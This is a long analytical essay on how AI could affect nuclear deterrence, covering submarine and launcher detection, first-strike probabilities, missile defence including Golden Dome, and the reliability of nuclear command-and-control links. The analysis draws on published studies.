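| 3 days | 1.4 million km² | 4,400 | 1,100 |
| 7 days | 7.6 million km² | 24,000 | 6,000 |

This simple calculation assumes that sensors never miss a boat inside their radius and, like the one for launchers, leaves out the extra needed for overlap. On the other hand, coasts cut off part of the circle, a patrolling boat rarely sails in a straight line for days, and the hunter may have some idea where it was heading.

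In practice a navy would search with a few moving hunters. Stefanick works through a case in which ten American attack submarines look for five missile boats in 3 million square kilometres of sea, roughly the size of Russia's or China's patrol areas. The assumptions favour the hunters, who know which fifth of the sea each boat is in, always detect it within 10 kilometres, and meet no opposition.

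At 10 kilometres an hour, two hunters need 63 days to sweep one boat's area. A single sweep would be enough if the boat kept still, but a moving boat may wander into water that they have already searched. The chance that they have found it after t days is then roughly

1 − e^(−t/63)

which takes about 180 days to reach 95 per cent. After 60 days the hunters have only about a 10 per cent chance of having found all five. If better software doubled their detection radius, that chance would rise to about 45 per cent. They would also have to keep hold of each boat until they had found the last one, because a disarming strike has to destroy them all at about the same time.

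### What AI can and cannot add

AI is most useful for picking faint machine noise out of the sounds of waves, shipping and animals. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so software that could recognise a signal a quarter as strong would double the detection radius. The hunter would then need only a quarter as many sensors to cover the same area (last column of the table).

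The sea varies by more than that, though. In the deep central part of the South China Sea, background noise can differ a hundredfold between winter and summer. By the same rule, this would change the detection radius tenfold, although the rule is rough because seawater also bends and absorbs sound. Published neural networks still do worse as the signal gets weaker relative to the noise, according to Stefanick, and the most successful ones build in knowledge of ocean physics. They also need recordings to learn from, and the crews of missile submarines on patrol try hard to avoid being recorded.

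Making the software more sensitive also produces more false alarms. If 490 sensors each make one decision a minute, they make about 700,000 a day. With one false alarm in every 100,000 decisions, a navy would have about seven false contacts a day to investigate, which it could manage. With one false alarm in every 1,000 decisions, it would have about 700 a day.

Combining many sensors could help more, because a sound too weak to identify from one recording might be clear from several together. But the sensors must send their raw recordings to one place. Cables can carry that much data, but sound signals through water generally can't. A sensor without a cable would have to process its own recording and send only a short report of whether it had detected a submarine, which would leave out much of the weak evidence that AI might have combined. Stefanick adds that once false alarms become dense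 enough, tracking programs can fail however much computing power they have.

AI can also plan where to search. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes Task Force Ocean, a programme of the US Office of Naval Research that tried to train software to outperform people at tracking tasks. Software that could correctly rule out half of a patrol area would halve the search time.

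Finally, AI could steer underwater drones that follow a submarine. According to calculations in a Chinese study that Stefanick cites, a large drone with an improved power source could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour. It could follow a submarine moving at that speed (5 knots) for about 12 days, but a missile submarine can stay at sea for months. If the submarine sped up to 19 kilometres an hour, the drone would run out of energy in about 29 hours. Diesel engines give more range, but a submarine can detect their noise.

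The drones would therefore have to work in relays. Stefanick assumes that a drone can call a replacement up to 10 kilometres away, and that the submarine may go anywhere in 10 million square kilometres. The hunter would need about 100,000 drones waiting at sea, plus others in transit or under repair. That number depends on how far a drone can send a message without being overheard, so a better autopilot or battery would not reduce it. The estimate is probably too high, since a drone could release a buoy and call for help by satellite. But the buoy might alert the submarine, and the replacement would still have to arrive before the first drone's battery ran out.

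### The transparent-ocean debate

Some analysts expect the combination of AI, drones and new sensors to overcome these limits. David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering in London, argues in *AI, drone ships and new sensors could leave submarines with few places to hide* that the submarine will remain a formidable weapon but "will no longer move unseen". *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent* (2020), from the ANU School of Cybernetics, describes the work of an Australian team led by Roger Bradbury, which thought the oceans would probably be transparent by the 2050s. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* expresses doubt that submarines can stay ahead of uncrewed hunters forever at an acceptable cost.

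China has a programme called Transparent Ocean. Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, testimony to a commission of the US Congress, describes its five planned layers:

- listening arrays and observatories on the seabed, joined by cables
- buoys that relay data by satellite, mobile network or sound
- ships and aircraft
- satellites
- AI software to combine all the data, which Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain"

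The German broadcaster DW reports that a Chinese research team has a similar aim and wants to build a network that learns as submarines change how they evade it. Horowitz says that Transparent Ocean is still in the research and prototype stage, and thinks the difficulty of communicating underwater makes full transparency unlikely.

The newest detailed study, Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (*International Security*, 2026), examines the technologies most often mentioned in this debate and finds that only one, AI applied to passive sonar, would improve detection. Sanchez calls the likely gains "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, a summary of his research for an MIT seminar, explains that quantum sensors and new acoustic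 sensors do not address what currently limits detection, and that satellites and lasers would need implausibly large advances to help.

By Stefanick's figures, a satellite searching for submarines with a laser would need about 2 kilowatts of laser power, a fifth of the minimum power of a laser weapon. A satellite in low orbit moves about 7,000 metres a second, so it would have to fire some 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine 10 metres wide with three of them. Cloud would still block the laser, and cloud covers between 50 and nearly 80 per cent of the Taiwan Strait.

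Vice Admiral Richard Seif, who commands the US submarine force, takes a position between the two camps. In *Preserving America's Undersea Advantage in the Indo-Pacific*, Seif (2026) expects China's sensors to cause "a narrowing of the stealth margin" near straits and other important waters, but not to make the whole ocean transparent. He was also asking for more money for submarines, so he had a reason to stress the threat without calling his own boats obsolete.

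The sceptics have the stronger argument about the open ocean, because they say which step in detection fails and by how much, while the optimists mostly extrapolate from progress in individual parts of the process. But the sceptics rely on unclassified research, and a navy that had found a way to track submarines would keep it secret. Forecasts of 20 years or more are also risky when AI is speeding up research. A better algorithm could appear without warning and be installed on existing sensors within weeks. Covering an ocean with new sensors, however, would take years, and Stefanick thinks other states would notice.

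### How submarines fight back

Navies can make submarines even quieter, but this is becoming less useful because the sea is getting noisier. Background noise in the Barents Sea, where Russian missile submarines patrol, has recently risen about tenfold per decade as shipping has increased. Climate change also alters how sound travels underwater, and so how well submarines can hide (*Climate Change and Military Power*, 2024). Software trained on old recordings may therefore need new ones.

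Decoys are cheap and already work without AI. A navy can record one of its own submarines and play the sound from an underwater drone. Russia's Surrogat drone, which can imitate a submarine, has an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres. If a hunter met one decoy for every day of searching and took 12 hours to rule each one out, the 63-day sweep would last about 95 days. This delay helps, but decoys alone will not protect a submarine unless there are many of them. Generative AI could make the sounds more varied and convincing, though Stefanick expects it to be only an incremental improvement on recordings.

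AI can also help a submarine captain avoid detection. It could identify distant ships and sonar pulses sooner, and suggest routes through water where sound carries poorly. A state can also use AI to find the forces searching for its submarines. It has most of the advantages near its own coast, where it can run cables ashore, recharge its drones nearby, use active sonar freely and collect years of local recordings to train its software.

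The two searches then become a race. If each side searches at random, the chance that the defender finds the hunter first is

defender's rate / (defender's rate + hunter's rate)

If a hunter would take 63 days on average to find the missile submarine, and the defender's sensors would take 20 to find the hunter, the sensors will find the hunter before it finds the submarine 76 per cent of the time. If more sensors cut the 20 days to 10, this rises to 86 per cent. A missile submarine can also lead any pursuer past a known group of sensors, a manoeuvre that navies call delousing.

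Stefanick concludes from these advantages that new technology will protect missile submarines more than it threatens them. His argument is convincing for a state that controls the sea and air around its patrol area. It would be much less convincing if an enemy had already destroyed that state's aircraft, cables and shore stations in a conventional war.

### Whose submarines are at risk

The late Owen Cote, an expert on submarine warfare, argued in *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans* (2019) that the danger to submarines depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where, and that undersea geography partly determines the outcome.

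The United States can hide its missile submarines most easily. It has 14, probably the quietest in the world, and their bases open onto two oceans. Their patrol areas are about ten times as large as the Russian or Chinese ones, so Stefanick's search would take ten times as long, or nearly five years for 95 per cent confidence in finding each boat. An enemy would do better to wait outside the bases, which is why the US Navy escorts its missile submarines to the places where they dive.

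Britain and France also have access to the Atlantic, but each has only four missile submarines and may have just one at sea. If an enemy has a 1 in 20 chance of following any given boat, a state with one boat on patrol has a 1 in 20 chance of losing its whole deployed force. A state with five boats at sea would have a 1 in 3.2 million chance of losing them all, provided the chance of each being followed was independent of the others. A new method of detection would break that independence. If there were a 1 in 100 chance that an enemy had one that worked everywhere, the state with five boats would have at least a 1 in 100 chance of losing them all, and adding more boats would do little to reduce it.

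China has the least favourable geography of the three largest nuclear powers. Its submarines have to pass through straits to reach the open Pacific, which gives hunters fewer places to look. The Miyako Strait is about 250 kilometres wide. Based on the Chinese estimates for seabed arrays, between two and 25 arrays would span it, depending on the noise, the water and the method of analysis. Better signal processing would matter most in straits, because hunters know where to put their sensors and can connect them to land.

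China can avoid the straits by keeping its boats in a bastion, a patrol area near home that ships, aircraft and sensors protect. Brookes (2026), the head of US naval intelligence, says in *Testimony of RADM Mike Brookes* that China's six missile submarines can now reach parts of the United States from inside the island chain that runs from Japan to the Philippines. The next class, with a longer-range missile, should reach much more of the country. Even so, Chinese military academics worry that American surveillance will detect their submarines as they leave port. Any that it misses are hard to find later. James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the Chinese submarines were not loud enough for the US Navy to count on finding them once a crisis had begun.

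Russia also uses bastions, in the Arctic and the Sea of Okhotsk. Its newest submarines are nearly as quiet as American ones, but Russia's northern bases have been within 200 kilometres of NATO territory since Finland joined. The safety of Russian and Chinese submarines depends partly on how many of its roughly 50 attack submarines the United States would use to hunt them. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would also need its attack submarines to sink ships and protect aircraft carriers.

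### Losing confidence without losing a submarine

A submarine crew cannot prove that nobody is following it. A navy can test its submarines against its own anti-submarine forces but not against an enemy's secret methods, so a government may doubt its submarines even if they are no easier to find than before. Shanahan warns that AI that could reliably locate submarines would erode confidence in retaliation and increase the incentive to strike first. A government that wrongly believed its enemy had such AI would have the same incentive.

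Leaders can see more to gain from launching early simply because they believe their submarines have become easier to find. If rumours of a breakthrough persuaded the leaders of the invented state that only half their weapons would survive, rather than nine in ten, they would think they had three times as much to gain from launching on warning, even if the rumours were false. They might also take more risks with automation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states are less likely to use AI dangerously in nuclear systems when they are confident they could retaliate.

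Ordinary naval operations could cause the same alarm. In a conventional war, American submarines might enter a Chinese bastion to sink attack submarines and come across missile submarines there. Chinese leaders would have trouble distinguishing such an operation from the start of a disarming strike, especially because an American commander in the Pacific said in 2018 that China's armed missile submarines "must be countered". The political scientist David Logan has suggested that Washington may have to limit such operations and accept losing some conventional advantage.

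Stupples suggests that transparency might instead make surprise attacks less tempting. That could be true of a submarine approaching an enemy coast to shorten its missiles' flight time, since the enemy would see it coming. It seems unlikely to be true of submarines that a state keeps for retaliation, because their owner would worry about losing them if it waited to use them.

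## Whether AI could make a disarming first strike possible

An attacker who could find submarines and mobile launchers would still be far from able to carry out a disarming strike. The attacker would also have to destroy nearly every weapon at about the same time, keep the order to retaliate from reaching the weapons that survive, and intercept any that are launched. AI might help with all of these tasks, so its effect on the whole attack could be larger than its effect on any one part.

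### Destroying everything at once

If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 10 targets, and the results don't affect one another, the chance of destroying all 10 is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. With 100 targets and a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need a chance of about 99.9 per cent against each.

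Larger powers also have several kinds of weapon. Suppose a state has 100 silos, 50 mobile launchers and four submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each silo, 95 per cent for each launcher and 90 per cent for each submarine. The attacker's chance of destroying everything is about 2 per cent. There is a 34 per cent chance that at least one submarine survives, perhaps with dozens of warheads.

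How much this discourages an attacker depends on how much retaliation it would accept. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, said in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that most academics think destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal is almost pointless, because the rest would still devastate the attacker. The rival view, which has long guided American policy, is that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. In the example of 100 targets at 99 per cent, a leader who insists on no retaliation has less than an even chance of success, while one who would tolerate up to two surviving missiles has a 92 per cent chance.

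Timing the strike is difficult too. Pimpale writes that a submarine missile on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes, whereas an intercontinental land-based missile takes about 30. If the attacker fires both at once, the submarine warheads land about 20 minutes before the others. If the attacker delays the submarine missiles so that all the warheads land together, the defender's satellites can detect the land-based launches half an hour before impact. Either way, a defender who is ready to launch under attack may launch some silo missiles before they are hit. AI could plan a better schedule, but the attacker would still need many fast weapons close to the target, or a way to blind the warning system.

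### Shared flaws and missing rehearsals

Multiplying the chances together assumes that the result for each target is independent of the others. In practice many results would have a common cause. If one program identifies all the launchers, a decoy that fools it once may fool it everywhere. In each row below, a target has about a 99 per cent chance of destruction.

| What can go wrong | Chance of destroying all 100 | Otherwise |
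|---|---|---|
| Separate failures at each target | 37% | Usually one or two survive |
| Separate failures, plus a 1 in 20 chance of a shared flaw | 86% | 9% chance that one or two survive, 5% that about 18 do |
| One shared cause decides everything | 99% | All 100 survive |

The middle row assumes a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each target if the flaw is absent and 82 per cent if it is present. Shared causes make complete success more likely and failure much worse. A breakthrough in AI could therefore matter more than a slightly better missile, since it might improve the attacker's chances against every launcher at once. But the attacker has to know how likely the flaw is. If he estimates 1 in 20 and the true probability is 1 in 4, his chance of destroying every target is 68 per cent, not the 86 per cent he expects.

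A defender can limit the damage from a shared flaw by keeping different kinds of weapon, because software that recognises lorries in satellite images cannot find submarines.

An attacker cannot measure the odds of a disarming strike succeeding by rehearsing it, a point Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress. Even if rehearsal were possible, the attacker would need 29 successes in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the strike works at least nine times in ten. Simulated attacks would only reflect their designers' guesses about what the enemy has hidden.

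Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. A careful president would probably doubt such a report, but because of automation bias, a leader who already wanted to strike might find it very persuasive.

### Catching the survivors

Although compounding hurts an attacker who has to destroy every target, it helps him when the enemy's weapons have to get past several obstacles. If a first strike destroys 95 per cent of the invented state's 200 warheads, 10 are left. If half of those never receive the order to launch, 5 are left, and if one in five of those malfunctions, 4 are. A defence that stops three out of four would let one through on average. If each warhead's chances are independent at every stage, the attacker would escape all retaliation about 37 per cent of the time, even though neither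 the communications attack nor the defence would have come close to disarming the enemy by itself. Winter-Levy points out that even delaying the order could help the attacker by giving him time to hunt for the remaining weapons.

Missile defence is the last of these obstacles, and it works far better against a few missiles than against many. In the next table, the defender has 100 interceptors, each with a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target. The defender can't tell warheads from decoys, and spreads the interceptors evenly across all incoming objects.

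| Warheads in the attack | Arriving, no decoys | Arriving, nine decoys per warhead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Almost none | About 1 |
| 50 | 12 or 13 | 45 |
| 500 | 450 | 495 |

AI could predict a missile's path sooner and help separate warheads from decoys. If it discarded nine in ten of the decoys in the middle row and never discarded a warhead, about 24 warheads would arrive instead of 45. But AI would need good data on enemy decoys to learn the difference, and the enemy has strong reasons to hide that data. Winter-Levy adds that a state could stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the data. A state could also bypass the defence with a weapon such as Poseidon, the long-range nuclear torpedo that Russia is developing.

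Interceptors in orbit would deal with decoys by hitting a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases anything. The trouble is that most of the satellites are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculate how many a defender would need. The distance an interceptor can cover in time is roughly

reach = interceptor speed × (burn time − release time)

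where release time is the delay between the enemy launch and the interceptor's departure. Take a speed of 4 kilometres a second and a missile that burns for 190 seconds. With a release time of 45 seconds, the reach is 580 kilometres. Cutting the release time to 15 seconds raises the reach to 700 kilometres, and because the area covered grows with the square of the reach, the defender needs about a third fewer satellites.

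A 15-second release would require a breakthrough in sensing and a highly automated command system. Stein and colleagues warn that it would leave practically no time for anyone to decide, and that the system might fire at a peaceful space launch. The enemy could also cancel the gain with faster-burning missiles. Against a missile that burns for 100 seconds, an interceptor's reach falls to 340 kilometres and the defender needs about four times as many satellites. With a more cautious release time of 30 seconds, stopping a handful of such missiles from North Korea would take more than 5,000 interceptors.

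### Where Golden Dome stands

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against missile attacks by any adversary, including Russia and China. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the resulting Golden Dome programme, set narrower priorities in September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). His priorities are defending against an attack by a "rogue nation" and against decapitation, a surprise attack on the leadership. The first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing systems, and the second, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

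The programme is still at an early stage. Its first large tests checked command software and the links between sensors and weapons, as DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests of parts for the orbiting interceptors, and flight tests should begin in 2027.

The Pentagon expects to spend $185 billion on Golden Dome over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had no detailed plan to work from, so it designed its own version of what the president ordered and estimated the cost at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* describes a system with 7,800 armed satellites, which could stop up to ten long-range missiles launched at nearly the same time. A full Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm it. Each satellite would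 cost $22 million and last five years, so replacements alone would cost about $34 billion a year. Guetlein rejects the estimate and has named AI among the technologies that could lower costs.

Golden Dome may lose its funding before it reaches any physical limits. Nearly all of its money has depended on special budget bills that the Republican majority can pass alone (Novelly 2026, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*). In November, Senate appropriators cut the president's $17 billion request in a draft bill (Lawrence 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). Guetlein had already warned that the effort would probably end without the extra money (Aviation Week, *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*).

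A defence that protected only the leadership could strengthen retaliation, because someone would be left to order it. Russian and Chinese planners can't be sure that the United States would protect only its leadership. Ten missiles, a tiny share of either country's full force, could be a large share of what survived an American first strike.

### How large a lead, and for how long

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to hold, partly because an attacker must get everything right at once, while the defender can often spoil the attack with simple measures such as netting over roads. A threatened state therefore doesn't need AI as good as its enemy's. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also doubt that a leader would risk a first strike on an untested plan, and note that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union.

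Pimpale thinks that cost, more than physics, has protected nuclear forces, and that a large lead in AI could remove this protection by the mid-2030s. The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends on weapons. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million, and AI cuts the cost of an interceptor a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall, which would make the two costs equal.

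Even a tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve. Pimpale cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper production. Pimpale argues that engineering and testing also account for most of the price of parts. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to determine which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, though its components may cost only a few thousand.

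The CBO's figures are a harder test of Pimpale's case. Its 7,800 satellites would cost about $172 billion to build, or $17 billion for each of the ten missiles they could stop. Even at a tenth of that price, intercepting a missile would cost $1.7 billion, far more than the enemy would spend to add one. But if a first strike destroys 95 per cent of the enemy's missiles, the enemy has to build 20 more to have one more survivor. At the reduced price, interception then costs the attacker about $86 million for each missile the enemy adds. The attacker also has to pay for destroying the other 19, but it is no longer so clear that the enemy can add missiles for less than the attacker spends to counter them. Pimpale's case is strongest if cheap surveillance, accurate missiles and cheap interceptors all become available together.

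They might not arrive together, and the defender would be reacting in the meantime. Winter-Levy compares the speed at which AI turns into military advantage with the speed at which the threatened state adapts. Counting from the day the attacker starts,

window of vulnerability = time to notice + time to respond − time to build

The table uses invented times.

| Attacker's project | Time to build | Defender notices after | Defender's response takes | Window |
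|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and interceptors, at an ordinary pace | 8 years | 1 year | 5 years | None |
| The same, with a large lead in AI | 3 years | 1 year | 5 years | 3 years |
| Software that finds launchers in existing images | 1 month | 12 months | 6 months | 17 months |

Much of the disagreement is therefore about the second row. If both sides get similar AI within a year or so, both can build faster and more cheaply, and most of the window closes. If one side keeps a large lead for several years, nets and decoys may not be enough, and new submarines would come too late. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within months, "could really change the calculus". Even then, Winter-Levy expects testing, doctrine and politics to slow a government down.

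The third row deserves more worry than it usually gets, because new software is much harder to notice than new satellites. But software alone would not hit the launchers or find the submarines, so such a window would be most dangerous for a small state that relies on mobile missiles. For the large nuclear powers, Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better case as long as a disarming strike requires years of visible construction.

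### Acting on the fear

A state that fears a disarming strike may change its forces even if the strike would fail. Suppose it wants ten warheads to survive. If it expects 10 per cent of its arsenal to survive, it needs 100 warheads. If it comes to believe that AI has cut the surviving share to 2 per cent, it needs 500. If that belief is wrong, the state's rival will face five times as many warheads for no reason, and may worry that its own silos are vulnerable.

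States can raise their alert level faster than they can build missiles. Pimpale expects them to rely more on launching under attack, and to threaten each other's satellites and chip industries, well before anyone completes the systems they fear. Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry about similar reactions, such as driving launchers faster to avoid detection, which will cause more accidents.

China's recent building fits this pattern, but it began too early for AI to be the main cause. Its three new missile fields have about 320 silos, according to Stein and colleagues, and analysts discovered the construction in 2021, before the recent surge in AI. Fear may not be the only motive. Vipin Narang, a former Pentagon official, has repeatedly argued that China built the fields to upset American force planning. Chinese officials reportedly said they would respond to missile defence as the Soviet Union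 did to President Reagan's plans in the 1980s, by building more missiles and preparing to attack the defence itself.

In October 2026 China tried to shoot down a missile with a projectile fired from a satellite, according to sources quoted in The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). It is not known whether the projectile hit. American officials worry that such a weapon could also attack satellites, which would include Golden Dome's interceptors. A US military official confirmed that China had tested a weapon in space (CBS News, *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon*). But the tracking company LeoLabs said it lacked the evidence to link the satellite's movements clearly to the test (Novelly, *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome*, 2026). The test shows competition over missile defence in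 space, but it is much weaker evidence of a reaction to AI.

Russia has worked for years to make its retaliatory forces harder for the United States to find and intercept. By 2019 it had deployed lasers with at least five divisions of mobile missiles to dazzle satellites that might be watching the launchers. President Vladimir Putin has suggested that Russia's new Sarmat missile can reach the United States over the South Pole, a route that would avoid much of the American warning and defence system. American officials say Russia is also working on a nuclear weapon for use in orbit, which could disable large numbers of satellites.

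AI may be adding to these old fears, since it makes satellite images more useful and could speed up missile defence. But better satellites and American missile defence explain the Chinese and Russian measures well enough without AI. Decoys designed to fool image-recognition software, or missile tests staged to mislead it, would be clearer signs of a reaction to AI, but a government using either would try to keep it secret.

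## Communications: getting the order to the forces after an attack

A submarine that survives a first strike cannot retaliate until its crew receives an order. An attacker who could keep the order from reaching any surviving crew would not have to find the submarines. If a state's weapons are hard to destroy, an attacker may therefore be tempted to target its communications instead.

### From the president to the crew

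*The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) counts more than 250 components in the American system, including satellites, radars, command posts, aircraft, telephone lines and radios. Different parts of the armed forces added them over some 70 years without a common design. The Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* lists two functions that follow the president's decision: sending an authenticated order to the forces and keeping control of whatever survives.

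The president gives the order and proves his identity with a code from a card he carries. Officers in the Pentagon war room then turn the order into a short coded text, called an emergency action message, and send it over every link they have. Each crew decodes the message and compares part of it with a sealed code from its own safe. A match shows that the sender had the right codes. At least two people must then act together to fire the weapons.

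If the Pentagon has been destroyed, the order can come from the headquarters of Strategic Command in Nebraska or from an aircraft. Some of the communications links that carry the order are much more likely to survive an attack than others.

| Link | What it does | Built to survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon war room and Strategic Command headquarters | Prepare and send the order | Not a direct hit, and everyone knows where they are |
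| E-4B aircraft | Flying command post for the president and senior officials | Yes, if it is in the air |
| E-6B aircraft | Relays orders to submarines and can launch silo missiles by radio | Yes, if it is in the air |
| AEHF military satellites | Carry orders worldwide | Yes against jamming, less so against anti-satellite weapons |
| Low-frequency shore stations | Reach submerged submarines | No, because their antennas are huge and fixed |
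| Telephone lines and undersea cables | Everyday traffic between fixed sites | Mostly not |

Cortino and Murphy add that experts often doubt whether even the toughened links would work after a nuclear attack.

Submarines are the hardest to reach. In seawater a radio signal falls to about a third of its strength over a depth of roughly

250 / √f metres

where f is the frequency in hertz. At 300 million hertz, a frequency that some military satellites use, this depth is about a centimetre and a half. At 20,000 hertz it is 1.8 metres, so a powerful transmitter can reach an antenna several metres down. A missile submarine therefore tows a long wire just below the surface and listens. Low frequencies carry little information, which is one reason for keeping the order short. They also need enormous antennas. The E-6B gets round this by trailing a wire several kilometres long while it circles.

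The submarine doesn't reply, because a transmission could reveal its position. Commanders therefore can't tell whether the crew got the message.

### Always on a valid order, never without one

American nuclear command has to ensure that weapons always fire when the president orders it and never fire by accident or without his authority. Officials call this the "always/never" requirement. The two goals conflict, because any check that stops false orders can also block a real one.

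Suppose that after an attack each of three independent links has a 70 per cent chance of delivering a real order, and that an enemy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of planting a convincing fake on any given link. The chances that a crew will act on a real order or a fake one both depend on how many links have to agree before it acts.

| Crew acts if the order arrives on | Real order works | Fake order works |
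|---|---|---|
| Any one link | 97% | 1 in 330 |
| Two links | 78% | 1 in 330,000 |
| All three links | 34% | 1 in a billion |

Good codes ease the conflict between getting real orders through and stopping false ones, because a crew that can recognise a fake can trust an order that arrives over a single link. Giving the codes to more people makes it harder for an attacker to stop retaliation by killing everyone who holds them, but it also makes an unauthorised order more likely. Pre-delegation and Perimeter, the Soviet-built system for passing on a launch order when leaders are dead, both favour ensuring retaliation over preventing an unauthorised launch.

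The same conflict affects Winnefeld's delayed order, which a president could cancel if a warning turned out to be false. The plan needs more reliable communications in a false alarm than in a real war, because an order to retaliate works reasonably well if most crews receive it, while a cancellation has to reach every crew. With ten submarines at sea and a 99 per cent chance of reaching each one, there is a 10 per cent chance that at least one crew misses the cancellation and fires. In the earlier example, the delayed order was safer than an immediate one only if cancellation failed less than once in 50 times, which would require about a 99.8 per cent chance of reaching each submarine. Several hours of repeated messages over undamaged links might achieve that.

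### When extra links help

With three independent links that each have a 70 per cent chance of working, the order fails only if all three fail:

1 − 0.3³ = 0.973

Three rather poor links give about a 97 per cent chance that the order gets through. But if there is also a 10 per cent chance that a single fault disables all three, the chance of success falls to 0.9 × 0.973, or about 88 per cent.

| Number of links | Independent failures only | With a 10% chance of a shared fault |
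|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 63% |
| 2 | 91% | 82% |
| 3 | 97% | 88% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 90% |

Adding more links cannot raise the last column above 90 per cent. Going from three links to five adds about two percentage points, while halving the chance of the shared fault adds nearly five. The shared fault might be a power failure, a flaw in software that all three links use, or the loss of a building that they all pass through.

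Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, uses network theory to explain why states build such weak points. A network with a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, which matters for nuclear orders, but it can collapse after losing one or two hubs. A network with many small nodes and many paths between them degrades slowly, but it costs more and is harder to run. The American warning system combines the two. Its sensors have become numerous and varied, so losing one does little harm. But their data increasingly flow through central processing hubs, which makes the network less safe than the number of sensors suggests.

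### Measuring whether the order would arrive

The US military tries to measure something close to c. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a June 2020 Strategic Command instruction that the Nautilus Institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Under the instruction, each armed service must estimate the chance that crews will receive a valid order and complete every step needed to fire within the time limit. Test flights start with a practice order where this is feasible. Twice a year, missile crews also rehearse a launch up to and including turning the keys, without firing anything.

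Strategic Command grades some links separately. It rates the radio link between the airborne command post and the silos as fully satisfactory if it works at least 99 per cent of the time over a year, and as unacceptable if it works less than 96 per cent of the time.

Hayes objects that planners then leave the crew figure out of the main calculation. They estimate a weapon's chance of arriving by multiplying its reliability by its chances of surviving before launch, penetrating defences and clearing the terrain. This uses s and p from the earlier formula but not c. The real figures are classified, but if, for illustration, a missile works 90 per cent of the time and its crew has an 85 per cent chance of receiving the order and acting on it, the combined figure is 76.5 per cent.

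Keeping c separate may be reasonable, since an average would hide the risk of losing every crew at once. But someone still has to consider the two together, and the released text gives no method for doing so. It also doesn't explain how a worse grade for a radio link should change the estimate for the crews who depend on it. The services choose their own methods, subject to approval, which makes their results hard to compare.

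The larger difficulty is that all these tests take place in peacetime. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear forces once in 27 months. He added that he couldn't really explain why the system worked so well, because its builders had put it together 50 years earlier along many different pathways. His record is good evidence that the system works on ordinary days, but almost no evidence of how it would work while someone was trying to destroy the links.

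Hayes draws on a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became US defence secretary. Carter argued that the chance of getting a message through keeps changing during a nuclear war. Explosions disturb the atmosphere and block radio for a time, aircraft fly out of range, batteries run down, and satellites lose the ground stations that control them. Any single figure for that chance would rest on so many assumptions that it would mean little.

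Damage to communications matters less if the forces can wait for the order. Suppose a damaged link has a 30 per cent chance of working in any given hour. A submarine crew that listens for six hours has an 88 per cent chance of getting the order if each hour's chance is independent of the hours before. If the link either works for all six hours or not at all, the chance stays at 30 per cent. Survivable forces therefore reduce the need for communications that work immediately, much as they reduce the need for an immediate decision, but they still need a link that eventually works.

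Hayes also fears that precise-looking reliability figures may encourage a president to use nuclear weapons. This fear is more speculative than the criticism of the peacetime figures, which doesn't depend on it. Strategic Command may also have revised its methods since 2020.

### How an attacker could cut the links

During the Cold War, American planners expected a Soviet attack to begin with strikes on communications. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*, many war games opened with Soviet warheads hitting Washington and exploding high above Nebraska. A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electrical equipment over a very large area. These strikes were meant to make the American retaliation "ragged", with fewer weapons arriving and their arrival less coordinated.

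An attacker whose decapitation strike only partly works may find that nobody is left with the authority to accept a ceasefire or tell the surviving crews to stop.

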